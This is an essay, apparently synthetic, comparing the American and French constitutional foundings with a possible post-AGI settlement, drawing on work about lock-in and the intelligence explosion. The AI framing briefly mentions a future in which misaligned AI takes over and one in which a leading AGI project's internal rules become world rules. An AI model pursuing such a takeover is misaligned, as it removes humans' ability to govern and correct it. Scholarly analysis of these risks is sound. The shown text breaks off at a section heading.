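# Five constitutional foundings as analogues for a post-AGI settlement

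## What a founding is, and why a post-AGI settlement is compared with one

A constitutional founding is the making of a new constitution whose makers claim authority from themselves or from the people, rather than from the rules they replace. The Americans who met in Philadelphia in 1787 carried out a founding, as did the South Africans who negotiated the end of apartheid in the 1990s. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a larger one after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines AGI as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

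A post-AGI constitutional settlement would be an agreement, or an imposition, on who holds power, who owns the resources that new technology opens up, and what standing AI systems have. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, set out a fairly concrete agenda in a January 2026 note on the "intelligence explosion", a very fast rise in AI capability and technology that would begin once AI does the research. The agenda covers how to protect democracy when machines can replace soldiers and police, and how people can keep economic influence when nobody needs their labour. It also covers who owns resources such as deuterium in seawater (a fuel for fusion), ocean surface for solar power, and space, as well as the rights of digital beings and limits on what kinds of AI anyone may build. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a similar list in *Preparing for the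 intelligence explosion*, and argue that people cannot always leave these problems for future AI systems to solve.

A post-AGI settlement might be agreed at an international convention, but it could also be imposed without any meeting. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how. Whoever builds the first AGI has to choose the document that governs its behaviour, which AI developers sometimes also call a constitution, and who gets the last word when that document is unclear. The obvious choice for the last word is the project's own board. If AI progress then becomes explosive and the project pulls far enough ahead, its internal rules become, in effect, the rules of the world. People in the industry were already worried about this in 2017. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by a political economist who studies constitutional design, begins with an email from that year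 in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI warned Elon Musk against any structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose.

There may also be no such moment. The same Forethought note lists one future in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments handle AGI without much difficulty, and another in which misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) takes over and there is no settlement.

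### The claim at issue

Ordinary political decisions are rarely permanent, because the next government can repeal what the last one passed. Several of these writers think a post-AGI settlement could decide far more of the future than any series of ordinary laws.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought, describes two limits on how long past rulers could control the future. Rulers died, and they could not fix the next generation's values or build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Invasion, revolt and new technology also repeatedly disrupted their plans. MacAskill thinks AGI could loosen both limits, partly because AI systems could interpret and enforce a constitution. He expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between how well and how badly things might turn out, to shrink by about a third this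 century. He thinks most of that reduction will come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure of a third is only his personal judgement.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a narrower claim, about what is feasible rather than likely, and the condition they set amounts to a founding. They argue that with AGI, an institution could pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

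Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object that the argument for lock-in depends on a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic superiority, which no entity in history has had. They also see no reason why the many rival groups in a liberal society would hand such power to anyone, when separated powers and regular elections exist to reassure them that nobody will get it. They conclude that the important question about lock-in is how a dominant institution could arise, which is a question about politics more than technology. They are right about the question, but they overstate how much the argument depends on dominance. Finnveden and his co-authors assume a dominant institution to show that stability is possible in at least that case, and add that values might settle down with much less effort.

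Goldstein and Salib also think that ordinary politics does more than its critics allow. Marx saw falling wages and concentrating wealth in early industry and predicted a crisis that only a new order could resolve. Elected governments responded with taxes and a welfare state whose details nobody could have predicted. This is a counterexample to the idea that only foundings matter, but their explanation of why it worked depends on something close to a founding. They argue that the poor could trust promises of redistribution because the vote, once extended, is hard to take back, since that requires a coup or the kind of broad consent that goes with making a constitution. If they are right, ordinary politics produced the welfare state, but within rules that it could not easily undo.

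### Five cases

Constitutional history is the best available record of rivals agreeing on new basic rules, or of victors imposing them. Most of the evidence comes from five foundings.

- The United States, 1787: thirteen states had a common Congress that could neither levy taxes nor enforce its decisions, and the makers had to strengthen the centre without driving the states away.
- France, 1791 and 1793: the revolutionaries had to say who ruled once the king no longer did so by right, and they answered first with a limited monarchy and then with a republic.
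- Japan, 1947: in a defeated country under American occupation, the makers had to take power from the emperor and the army and give it to an elected parliament.
- West Germany, 1949: the founders had to build a democracy in one part of a divided and occupied country, and to keep it from destroying itself as the Weimar Republic had done.
- South Africa, 1996: the negotiators had to move power from a white minority to the whole population without a civil war.

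The list includes bargains between rivals, a revolution, and two constitutions written under an occupier's supervision, so it has precedents for both agreement and imposition. None of these foundings covered the whole world. Each country had neighbours and foreign powers that could help, threaten or invade the new order, while a global settlement would have no outside powers.

### Constituent power

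In his pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?*, published in January 1789, the French clergyman Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès gave the classic account of where a new constitution gets its authority, if not from the old one. A parliament or a court exists only because a constitution creates it and defines its powers, so no such body can be the source of the constitution. The source must exist before all of them, and for Sieyès it was the nation. He distinguished constituent power, the authority to make a constitution, from the constituted powers that a constitution grants.

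Sieyès's argument that the nation stands above every constitution raises two difficulties. A nation cannot draft clauses, so some group has to act in its name, and any group can claim to do so. The nation could also presumably replace the new constitution whenever it likes, so the argument gives founders the authority to write a constitution but not to make it permanent.

A founding need not break the law. Japan's 1947 constitution was adopted through the amendment procedure of the 1889 imperial constitution, yet its preamble is written in the name of the Japanese people, who had been the emperor's subjects under the older constitution. It counts as a founding because of the authority its makers claimed, whatever procedure they followed.

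Founders usually mean their work to outlast them. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt cites the American preamble's aim of securing liberty "to ourselves and our Posterity" and argues that liberals ought to take the reference to posterity seriously. The legal tool for making a rule last is entrenchment, which makes the rule harder to change than ordinary law, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote. The strongest form is the eternity clause, which forbids certain amendments altogether. Entrenchment is good evidence of what founders wanted to last, but much weaker evidence of what actually lasted.

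In describing outcomes, we call a founding decisive if it settled a disputed question for decades, so that rivals then competed within its rules. We call it fragile if one foreseeable shock ended it or could have done so. A founding can be both, since a constitution can govern a country for a century even if it depended in its first year on a handful of votes or on one person staying alive.

### What it means to fix something

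We can't answer whether the convention of 1787 fixed the American future until we name a specific feature, such as the four-year term for the head of the executive. We also have to describe that feature at a sensible level of detail, because everything persists under a loose enough description and nothing does under a minute enough one.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most useful definition of lock-in for this comparison. A feature of society locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. The uncertainty is that of an imagined observer who is extremely well informed and has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course, rather than that of people living at the time.

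The rival definition of lock-in is based on whether change is possible. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes existential catastrophe as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and Finnveden and his co-authors quote the book as saying that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Applying this definition requires specifying which actors count and what options each of them has, which is awkward when the actors were designed to dislike change. MacAskill raises a related objection in the Forethought essay. He considers rulers who could alter the social order at any time, but never will, a central example of lock-in, and the definition excludes them.

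Constitutions show the difference. Imagine a country where a bare majority in parliament could abolish elections, but no party would consider it. Elections there are easy to change but almost certain to continue. If their continuation was once in real doubt, they are locked in under the Finnveden definition but not under Ord's. The Finnveden definition also allows for a society that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as a democratic vote, which is roughly what an amendment clause is for.

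Its inventors admit that it treats a rash decision and a long-considered one alike if both make the future equally predictable. It also sets no threshold for how large a reduction in uncertainty must be to count.

Uncertainty can fall before anyone drafts a constitution, which matters a good deal for Japan and West Germany. The Allies had defeated, disarmed and occupied both countries before drafting began. They had also abolished Germany's national government, while in Japan they left the emperor, cabinet and parliament in place and ruled through them. By the end of 1945, a well-informed observer might already have ruled out a return to Nazi rule in Germany or to the army's dominance in Japan. To that extent, the constitutions recorded what the war had settled.

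### Persistence and contingency

Formal persistence means that a rule's text stays in force, and functional persistence means that people obey the rule in practice, whatever happens to the text. The Weimar constitution of 1919 persisted formally under Hitler, whose government ignored it but never repealed it. A rule can also persist functionally without its original text, as when a country replaces its constitution but keeps choosing its parliament exactly as before.

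Contingency is the degree to which an outcome would not have come about without the founding. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) split the value of any state of affairs into its significance (average value per unit of time) and its persistence (how long it lasts). They then ask how much of the total is due to a particular decision, which requires comparing it with what would have happened otherwise.

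Suppose a founding introduces a rule, such as a secret ballot, and people follow it for 100 years. Let *T* be those 100 years, and let *T*₀ be how many of them would have had a secret ballot even without the founding. The founding accounts for *T* − *T*₀ years, and the contingency of the rule is (*T* − *T*₀)/*T*.

| What would have happened without the founding | Years due to the founding | Contingency |
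|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts the same rule at once and keeps it | 0 | 0 |
| Parliament adopts it five years later and keeps it | 5 | 0.05 |
| Parliament adopts it at once and repeals it after 30 years | 70 | 0.7 |
| Nobody ever adopts it | 100 | 1 |

In the top row, the rule lasted a long time, but the founding did nothing to keep it in place. The row with the repeal shows that entrenchment can matter even for a rule that everybody wanted at the start, because the founding kept that rule in place for the 70 years after enthusiasm for it would have faded.

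In his review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) doubts that any historical example convincingly scores high on significance, persistence and contingency together. The book's longest example is the campaign against slavery. Plant argues that similar ideas about rights tend to occur to many people at around the same time, so he estimates that such movements would otherwise have arisen decades later. Even if the early abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, which he regards as generous, that is 0.03 per cent of the million years that interest MacAskill. Plant concludes that, unless someone can say what is different now, past failure to shape the distant future is a reason to expect further failure.

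MacAskill's own candidate for a success is the American founders. He argues in the Forethought essay that they wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and that those values have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years (a count that must start before the Constitution). If the United States then wins the race to superintelligence, and AI systems enforce institutions built on those values, the founders will have steered the very long run. But this has not happened yet, so the case cannot answer Plant, and neither can the other four foundings, which are all younger. Foundings can still be used to test a more modest version of the claim, that they decide more than ordinary politics does over decades and centuries.

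### What the evidence can show

Nobody can rerun 1787 without the convention, so every estimate of how easily events could have gone differently is an inference. Case histories are most useful for showing who could have blocked the outcome, how close the alternatives came, and whether practice later followed the text. Comparing the five may suggest which conditions accompany a decisive founding, but it cannot show how often foundings succeed, because historians remember these five for their consequences and the many less consequential constitutions are missing. Statistics on all national constitutions do give rates, but mainly for how long texts formally last, because researchers can date a text's adoption and replacement far more easily than they can measure obedience to it.

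Formal models derive the conditions under which a constitution is self-enforcing, meaning that those with power find it in their interest to obey without outside compulsion. Historians have to find out whether a given country met those conditions. Whether founders may bind people who are not yet born is a moral question, which evidence about how long constitutions last cannot settle. There is no post-AGI settlement to observe. The most useful contribution of the writing on AI is its account of which causes of past constitutional failure AI could remove, which answers Plant's question about what is different now. That account needs checking against how constitutions have actually failed.

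## The United States, 1787 to 1791

When the War of Independence ended in 1783, the thirteen American states shared a Congress that, under the Articles of Confederation, could ask them for money and troops but could not make them comply. Harvard Magazine's *Michael Klarman reinterprets the American founding* (2017) recounts that a severe depression followed the war and that most states raised taxes during it to pay their war debts. In 1786 farmers in western Massachusetts, who were losing their land over these taxes, rose up in Shays's Rebellion.

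Most leading politicians agreed that Congress needed revenue of its own, but Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation required all thirteen state legislatures to consent to any amendment. Congress asked twice for the power to tax imports, and each time a single state blocked it, first Rhode Island and later New York. In 1786, when New York was the last holdout, its legislature asked for concessions in return for its consent, including permission to pay the state's share in its own paper money.

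### A convention that exceeded its instructions

In September 1786 delegates met at Annapolis to discuss trade. They were too few to do any business, so they called for a larger convention in Philadelphia the following May. The plan could easily have failed. Klarman (2011), in *The Founding Revisited*, a review of Pauline Maier's history of ratification, says Shays's Rebellion led Congress to endorse it and George Washington to attend.

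The convention sat from 25 May to 17 September 1787, with delegates from every state except Rhode Island. Fifty-five delegates attended and thirty-nine signed the Constitution, according to Carey and McClellan in *Federalist*. Edmund Randolph and George Mason of Virginia and Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts stayed to the end but refused to sign.

Congress had called the meeting to revise the Articles. Within days the delegates took up the Virginia Plan, James Madison's scheme for a new national government, and people have argued ever since about whether they were allowed to do this. In *Federalist, no. 40* (January 1788), Madison considered the resolution of Congress and the broader wording from Annapolis, under which the delegates were to devise whatever further provisions they thought necessary. The Independence Institute's *Defending the Constitution* (2021) says that most delegates had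 full authority to propose a new government.

Those arguments don't excuse Article VII, even if they excuse the drafting. Under it, the Constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once nine state conventions approved it, whatever the other four states or any legislature decided. Madison conceded in *Federalist No. 40* that the convention had departed from its commission on this point. Finkelman, in *The Nefarious Intentions of the Framers*, quotes Madison's later defence in Virginia, where he asked whether the country should put up with the worst faults of the Articles just because "the petty state of Rhode Island" refused to fix them. Congress sent the plan to the states without approving or rejecting it.

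The delegates met behind closed doors and swore themselves to secrecy. Madison later said that an open convention would probably have produced no constitution. Secrecy also kept opponents from organising for four months, because they did not know what the convention would propose. Klarman, in *The Constitution as a Coup Against the Public Opinion*, points out that eight or ten men had declined their appointments, among them Patrick Henry, the most powerful politician in Virginia. Two of New York's three delegates went home early in protest, hoping to deny the convention legitimacy, but their absence left it more nationalist.

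Klarman regards the Constitution as a coup against public opinion. It gave Congress almost unlimited power to tax and raise armies, and it replaced annual elections with terms of two, four and six years. Its supporters, the Federalists, also had advantages during ratification. Only about twelve of some ninety newspapers printed much criticism, and in South Carolina the coastal districts, with a fifth of the white population, elected three-fifths of the ratifying convention. Finkelman replies that a coup involves force or the threat of it, and that the states could easily have stopped the Constitution. He also notes that Madison and his allies had opposed its least democratic feature, the equal representation of states in the Senate. Finkelman is right that "coup" is the wrong word, but Klarman's evidence shows that voters had little chance to choose anything between the Articles and the convention's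 text.

### The bargains over the Senate and slavery

The dispute over representation almost ended the convention. Under the Articles each state had one vote in Congress. Delegates from large states wanted seats in proportion to population, which small states feared would leave them powerless. Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed seats by population in the House of Representatives and equal votes for the states in the Senate. The Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention* reports that in the debate of 7 July Gerry called this the critical question and said he would rather accept equality than have no agreement. *Notes of Rufus King in the Federal Convention of 1787* records Madison's objection the same day that equal votes would let a minority of the people hold up the majority until the minority got its way. A few days before the vote on the compromise, Washington wrote to Hamilton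 that he almost regretted coming. The compromise passed on 16 July by five delegations to four, with Massachusetts split.

Slavery produced a separate set of bargains. The three-fifths clause counted three-fifths of a state's enslaved people towards its seats in the House. Since enslaved people could not vote, this gave white voters in the slave states extra weight in Congress. It also gave them extra weight in choosing the president, because each state has as many electors as members of Congress. Another clause barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and a third required free states to return people who had escaped. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney told South Carolina's legislature that its delegates had got the best terms they could for protecting what he regarded as property.

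Finkelman thinks the slave owners won these terms largely by bluster, though nobody at Philadelphia tested their threat to stay out of the Union. His view is plausible for Georgia, at least. Washington believed that the state ratified quickly because it needed federal troops against Native Americans. If he was right, Georgia would have struggled on its own.

### Nine states instead of thirteen

Article VII weakened the bargaining position of every state that hesitated. Amending the Articles of Confederation had required all thirteen states, so the last to agree could demand almost anything. Once nine were enough to adopt the Constitution, the last states faced a union that already existed. It could deny them military protection and tax their trade, and it could choose a capital and amend the Constitution without them. North Carolina rejected the Constitution in 1788 and ratified it the following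 year. Rhode Island held out until 1790, when Congress threatened it with trade sanctions.

Even with this advantage, the Federalists came close to losing. According to *Constitution, Ratification of*, they avoided defeat in New Hampshire in February 1788 only by accepting a four-month adjournment. Teaching American History's *The Six Stages of Ratification* estimates that when the June conventions opened, delegates were evenly split in New Hampshire (52–52) and Virginia (84–84), while opponents led 46–19 in New York. The table gives the close results, though the Bill of Rights Institute's *Handout A* records one fewer vote against in New Hampshire than the table does.

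| State | Date | For | Against | Switched votes needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts (6th) | 6 February 1788 | 187 | 168 | 10 |
| New Hampshire (9th) | 21 June 1788 | 57 | 47 | 5 |
| Virginia (10th) | 26 June 1788 | 89 | 79 | 5 |
| New York (11th) | 26 July 1788 | 30 | 27 | 2 |
| Rhode Island (13th) | 29 May 1790 | 34 | 32 | 1 |

Sage American History's *Ratification of the Constitution* calculates that seventeen switched votes would have defeated ratification in Massachusetts, Virginia and New York. That would have left eight states, one short of the nine Article VII required. If every other vote had stayed the same, losing any two of the three would still have left nine. But the votes were not independent. Massachusetts was the first state where the Federalists overcame serious opposition, and a defeat there might have stopped their run of victories. New York probably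 ratified only because ten states already had, and because New York City was threatening to secede from the state and join them. Klarman also doubts that a union without some of its largest states would have survived, even with nine ratifications.

Opponents in New York and Virginia chose late dates for their conventions to gain time to organise, but by the time either state voted, nine others had ratified. If either had met early and refused, momentum might have turned against ratification. The founding was therefore fragile in the sense used here, since a single foreseeable defeat in the winter of 1788 could have ended it.

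### The promise of amendments

The common textbook account that the Federalists won ratification by agreeing to a bill of rights is partly a myth, as Raphael (2016) explains in *10 Things Pauline Maier Taught Us About Ratification*. Opponents wanted amendments before ratification, or a second convention that could reconsider everything. In Massachusetts, the Federalists instead proposed that the convention ratify unconditionally and recommend amendments for later. This promise was weak, but it won over the few delegates they needed. The nine amendments that Massachusetts recommended were not a bill of rights. They dealt mostly with matters such as federal court jurisdiction and commercial monopolies, and the convention voted down a list of rights that Samuel Adams proposed.

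Klarman's review treats the concession as a bill of rights, which Raphael considers a misreading of Maier. The disagreement matters because the amendment that opponents wanted most would have changed the structure of the government. Every convention that recommended changes asked that Congress request money from the states before imposing direct taxes on people. Madison and Washington feared that a second convention would adopt this amendment, which they thought would destroy the Constitution's main achievement.

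Madison did not take a bill of rights seriously until he needed one to win election. Running for the House in 1789 in a district with many worried Baptists, he promised to support amendments protecting liberties, and he narrowly won. He kept his promise in Congress, against the wishes of many Federalists who thought other business was more urgent. His proposals protected rights but left out almost all the structural changes that opponents of the Constitution wanted, and they removed much of the demand for a second convention. The House rejected a proposed amendment on taxes by 39 to 9. One critic in Congress compared Madison's amendments to a frothy dessert, but Congress sent twelve amendments to the states, which had ratified ten by the end of 1791.

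Madison had also wanted the Constitution to begin by declaring the people's right to reform or change their government. Lepore, in *Neither Bone Nor Stone*, calls this proposal his failed first amendment. The Constitution kept a procedure for changing the government but did not include a general statement of the right.

### How Article V works

Article V sets out the procedure.

1. Two-thirds of each house of Congress propose an amendment. Alternatively, two-thirds of the state legislatures (now 34 of 50) can require Congress to call a convention to propose amendments. No such convention has ever met.
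2. Congress decides whether the state legislatures or specially elected state conventions will vote on it.
3. The amendment takes effect when three-quarters of the states (now 38) ratify it. The president has no formal part.

The Constitution gave two subjects extra protection from amendment. No amendment could change the slave-import clause before 1808. No state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so even a small state can veto the change when the other 49 agree. The second restriction is close to an eternity clause, although a state could waive it for itself.

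This procedure was generous by the standard of the Articles, since ten of the thirteen states could now ratify an amendment that had previously required all of them. Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, argues in *We the People* (2025) that the founders saw amendment as a way to allow change without violence. In *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?*, she counts some 12,000 amendments introduced in Congress but only 27 ratified. The American states, by contrast, have ratified nearly 7,000 of the about 10,000 amendments formally proposed to their own constitutions. Americans are evidently willing to amend constitutions when the rules make it feasible.

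The 27 amendments came in clusters. Ten arrived together in 1791, three in the five years after the Civil War, and four between 1913 and 1920. Lepore thinks that Article V stopped working after 1971, because of political polarisation and because campaigners turned to influencing the Supreme Court instead. The states have ratified only one amendment since then, in 1992, and it was a rule on congressional pay left over from Madison's twelve. There was an earlier and slightly longer gap from 1804 to 1865. In *The Philosophy of Amendment*, Lepore (2024) describes those years as a contest over interpretation among rivals that included the states and the Supreme Court. That period ended in civil war, so it offers little reassurance about the current gap.

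### Why the losers stayed

After losing in Virginia, Henry kept working against the new government. He got the legislature to send two opponents of the Constitution to the Senate instead of Madison. He had Madison's House district drawn to include hostile counties, and he and his allies recruited James Monroe to run against Madison there. Henry meant these moves to weaken the Constitution, but they also committed his side to winning offices the Constitution had created. Monroe lost to Madison and later became president. Gerry, who had refused to sign the Constitution, and George Clinton, who had led the opposition in New York, each became vice president.

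Opposition to the Constitution faded quickly. New York chose Federalists for both Senate seats and four of its six House seats, and by 1791 hardly anyone was calling for a second convention. This was partly because several states had given the losing side a hearing. Maier contrasts Massachusetts, where delegates debated the text paragraph by paragraph for four weeks, with Pennsylvania, where Federalists had opponents dragged into the chamber to make up a quorum, which left lasting resentment.

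Washington also made a powerful executive easier to accept, because most people assumed he would be the first president. When he left after two terms, his opponents had reason to think they could win the presidency.

The Constitution also let Congress raise revenue from import duties, so the states no longer had to tax farmers heavily to meet its requests. In 1790 Congress took over the states' war debts, which gave creditors throughout the country a stake in the new government. Prosperity had returned by the summer of 1789, so it is hard to say how much of the Constitution's popularity came from its merits and how much from good timing. The founding still settled the question of national power over revenue, since later parties argued about which taxes Congress should levy but rarely about whether it should have to ask the states for money.

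### The failure of the settlement on slavery

The slave-import clause worked as written, and Congress banned the trade from January 1, 1808. The larger bargain held for some seventy years and then failed. The Constitution had left unclear whether Congress could ban slavery in the western territories, and each new state threatened to upset the Senate's balance between free and slave states. In 1857 the Supreme Court tried to end the argument by ruling that Congress had no such power. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery from spreading. He carried none of the slave states, and eleven of them left the Union.

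Finkelman writes that the Constitution made it impossible to end slavery through any normal political process. Article V required three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment, so the fifteen states that allowed slavery in 1860 could have blocked abolition by amendment until the Union had sixty states. This gave opponents of slavery no realistic prospect of success, but it did not make slave owners feel safe either. In March 1861 Congress tried to reassure them by proposing an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it. Stronger entrenchment could not help once one side doubted that the rules would protect it and thought it could leave.

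The Civil War made possible three amendments that could not have passed under Article V before it. Ratified between 1865 and 1870, they abolished slavery, made everyone born in the country and subject to its jurisdiction a citizen, and forbade states to deny the vote on grounds of race. Southern states evaded the last of these for most of a century while its text stayed in force, so it persisted formally but not functionally.

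### Were there later foundings?

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, argues that Americans have remade their constitution more than once. He calls the founding, Reconstruction (the remaking of the South after the Civil War) and the New Deal "constitutional moments". *Radical Constitutional Change* (Prakash and Sunstein, 2025) lists the four stages of a moment in his original account: signalling, when leaders announce that they want fundamental change; proposal, when they put forward a programme; mobilised public deliberation, when they fight for it during a period of unusual public attention; and codification, when they have the result written into law.

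The argument depends on the irregularity of 1787. If the founders could validly ignore Article XIII because the people endorsed the result, later generations could go around Article V in the same way. Reconstruction partly did so. Congress would not seat most of the defeated states until they had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure based on consent. The New Deal made its central change without an amendment. The Supreme Court struck down much of Franklin Roosevelt's economic programme, voters re-elected him by a landslide in 1936, and in 1937 the Court began to uphold laws like those it had rejected.

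Klarman's reply concerns the founding, the first of the three moments. Some scholars give it special authority because they believe its makers set aside private interests for the common good. Klarman finds private interests everywhere: creditors wanted a ban on paper money, merchants wanted tariffs, and New Jersey wanted to stop paying New York's import duties. The founding therefore does badly if judged by whether its deliberation was high-minded. Klarman suggests that the Constitution may have become legitimate simply because people came to accept it.

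Prakash and Sunstein argue that nobody has found reliable criteria for recognising a constitutional moment. Ackerman himself later replaced his four stages with a longer sequence. Prakash and Sunstein also think that legal elites drive much of the change he attributes to the people. David Strauss, another legal scholar, explains a good deal of that change by judges altering the law case by case, without relying on constitutional moments.

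Reconstruction comes close to being a founding by the definition used here, because it changed who belonged to the political community and required military force, but its leaders claimed to act under Article V's amendment procedure. The New Deal is better described as a reinterpretation. Nobody replaced the constitution or claimed to, and a later court could undo the change by reinterpreting the constitution again.

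Recent disputes over presidential power have made that possibility less theoretical. Writing in 2025, Prakash and Sunstein listed several attempts by Donald Trump's second administration to overturn settled understandings, which remained in dispute in 2026. The administration sought to narrow birthright citizenship. It also claimed the right to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, contrary to a 1935 Supreme Court decision, and to withhold money that Congress had told it to spend. None of these attempts involved a constitutional amendment. The text of 1787 gives "the executive power" to the president but doesn't explicitly mention dismissing officials or declining to spend, so both sides could claim to be following it. Prakash and Sunstein thought it too early to tell whether this would be radical change.

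### What lasted, and what the convention caused

The table shows what happened to the main features of the settlement. The last column gives a judgement on the harder question of whether something similar would have come about anyway.

| Feature | What became of it | Without the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Congress can tax without asking the states | Held; an amendment of 1913 allowed a general income tax | A tax on imports was likely; so broad a power was not |
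| Equal votes in the Senate | Held | State equality already existed under the Articles |
| Four-year presidential term | Held; an amendment of 1951 limits presidents to two elected terms | Unlikely in this form; four delegations once voted for life tenure |
| State legislatures choose senators | Amended in 1913 | The states already chose their members of Congress |
| Protection of slavery | War, then amendment | Slavery would have continued in the South; its extra seats are doubtful |
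| National guarantees of rights | Added in 1791; courts later applied most of them to the states | Likely under any strong national government, since states had their own |
| Limits on federal regulation of the economy | Loosened by interpretation, especially after 1937 | Unclear |
| Courts can strike down laws | Grew by interpretation; ratifying conventions barely discussed it | Unclear |

Congress's power to tax is the strongest candidate for an outcome that was both lasting and contingent. Each earlier proposal for import duties had failed because a single state blocked it, so Congress would probably have gained some national revenue eventually. But a second convention would probably have required Congress to ask the states for money before taxing people directly, and Madison prevented one from meeting.

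Equal votes in the Senate have outlasted almost everything else, yet the convention carried them over from the Articles of Confederation. The founders added the protection in Article V, which prevents a state from losing its equal vote without its consent. This protection made no difference in 1787, when the small states could insist on equality anyway, but it has mattered a great deal since, because California, with about 37 million people at the 2010 census, has the same number of senators as Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000.

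## France, 1791 and 1793

In May 1789, two months after the American Constitution took effect, the Estates-General, an assembly of French clergy, nobles and commoners, met at Versailles. Louis XVI had summoned it because the crown was nearly bankrupt. In June the commoners' deputies declared themselves the National Assembly and swore not to separate until France had a constitution. France had no states whose approval they needed, and they did not ask voters to ratify the constitution. They finished it in September 1791, and it governed France for less than eleven months. Voters approved a republican constitution in 1793, but it never took effect.

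### A king who could only delay

The Assembly's first constitutional committee proposed two chambers and an absolute veto for the king. As Lumen Learning's *Constitutional Monarchy* recounts, the deputies rejected both. They chose a single chamber and a suspensive veto, which could delay a law but not block it permanently.

The *Constitution de 1791* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2009) gave the chamber 745 members, elected for two years. The king chose the ministers, but he could not take them from among the deputies, introduce bills or dissolve the chamber. If he refused a decree, it became law only when the next two legislatures had each passed it again in the same words. The first legislature was due to sit until the end of April 1793, so a decree he vetoed during its term could not become law before May 1795. He could not veto decrees on taxes or the prosecution of ministers.

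Voting depended on wealth. An "active" citizen was a man of at least 25 who paid direct tax worth three days' labour, was not a servant, had enrolled in the national guard and had sworn the civic oath. About 4.3 million men qualified. People called the rest passive citizens, a term that does not appear in the constitution. Active citizens chose roughly one elector for every hundred active citizens, and the electors chose the deputies. Electors had to own or rent property worth between 100 and 400 days' labour, depending on the place and the kind of tenure.

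### The ten-year revision rule

Sieyès had argued that the nation could change its constitution whenever it liked. The deputies accepted this in principle but did not want anyone to act on it soon. Fernández Sarasola (2019), in *La «constitución generacional» en el pensamiento revolucionario francés*, follows their attempts to reconcile the two positions.

Followers of Sieyès, such as Jérôme Pétion, thought that any assembly with the power to revise the constitution also had the power to replace it. They wanted such an assembly to meet at fixed intervals, and Pétion suggested every twenty years, with the first within ten. Nicolas Frochot, a lawyer from Burgundy, replied that the people already delegated part of their power when they elected a legislature, so they could also authorise an assembly to change only certain articles. He also warned that factions would time their attacks to a scheduled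 revision. Isaac Le Chapelier feared a financial crisis each time the date approached. An early draft nevertheless set the first revision for 1 June 1800. Fernández Sarasola finds it inconsistent that the deputies who considered constituent power unlimited also tried to give it a timetable.

Others wanted to forbid revision for thirty years. François Tronchet thought the Assembly had no right to do this, and persuaded it to invite the nation to wait instead. The debate of 2 September 1791, printed as Jacques-Guillaume Thouret's *Acte constitutionnel*, shows how hard it was to word such an invitation. Thouret, who presented the text for the drafting committees, read out an article declaring that it was in the general interest for the nation to suspend its right of revision until 1821. Tronchet complained that this had turned his advice into something like a command. Adrien Duport pointed out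 that telling people not to change the constitution for thirty years implied that they should change it afterwards.

Thouret gave way the next day. In the Archives parlementaires' *Adoption de l'article 1er de la Constitution*, he conceded that many people would read the invitation as a summons to a constituent assembly in thirty years' time. Pétion tried to object to the new wording, but other deputies shouted him down and closed the debate.

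The final rule acknowledged the nation's permanent right to change its constitution, but recommended using only the procedure it set out. The dates are calculated from the two-year terms.

| Legislature | Term | Part in a revision |
|---|---|---|
| First | October 1791 to April 1793 | May not propose any change |
| Second | May 1793 to April 1795 | May not propose any change |
| Third | May 1795 to April 1797 | May request a change to a named article, in the last two months of its final session |
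| Fourth | May 1797 to April 1799 | Must repeat the request, again in its last two months |
| Fifth | May 1799 to April 1801 | Must repeat it around the end of its first year, well before the next election |
| Sixth | From May 1801 | Sits with 249 extra members as an Assembly of Revision and decides |

The earliest lawful change could therefore have come in May 1801, almost ten years after the constitution was completed. Fernández Sarasola reads the ban differently, as a pause after each request for revision, which would have allowed a first change in 1797. But the draft that Thouret read out named "the first and the second legislature", and Tronchet said the ban ruled out any motion before the third.

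Revising the 1791 constitution required no special majority at any stage, and the king could not veto it, but the process took years. Article V of the American Constitution requires very broad agreement, but with that agreement an amendment can pass within months. In France, even a unanimous country would have had to wait until 1801, unless it ignored the revision procedure and relied on the nation's right to change its constitution, which the French article on revision also acknowledged.

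### Authors barred from office

In May 1791 Maximilien Robespierre persuaded the Assembly to make its own members ineligible for the next legislature. He presented this as proof that they were not writing a constitution for their own benefit. The constitution also barred them from becoming ministers for two years after they left the Assembly. Out of the same suspicion, it barred members of the last legislature to request a constitutional change from sitting in the assembly that decided on it.

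As a result, none of the 745 deputies who met in October 1791 had helped to write the constitution they were supposed to operate. James Madison, by contrast, had a seat in the first American Congress and used it to prevent a second convention. His French counterparts had to work from outside the legislature. Antoine Barnave, a leading moderate, sent secret advice to the queen, while Robespierre built his following in the Jacobin Club, a political society in Paris.

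### From the clergy oath to August 1792

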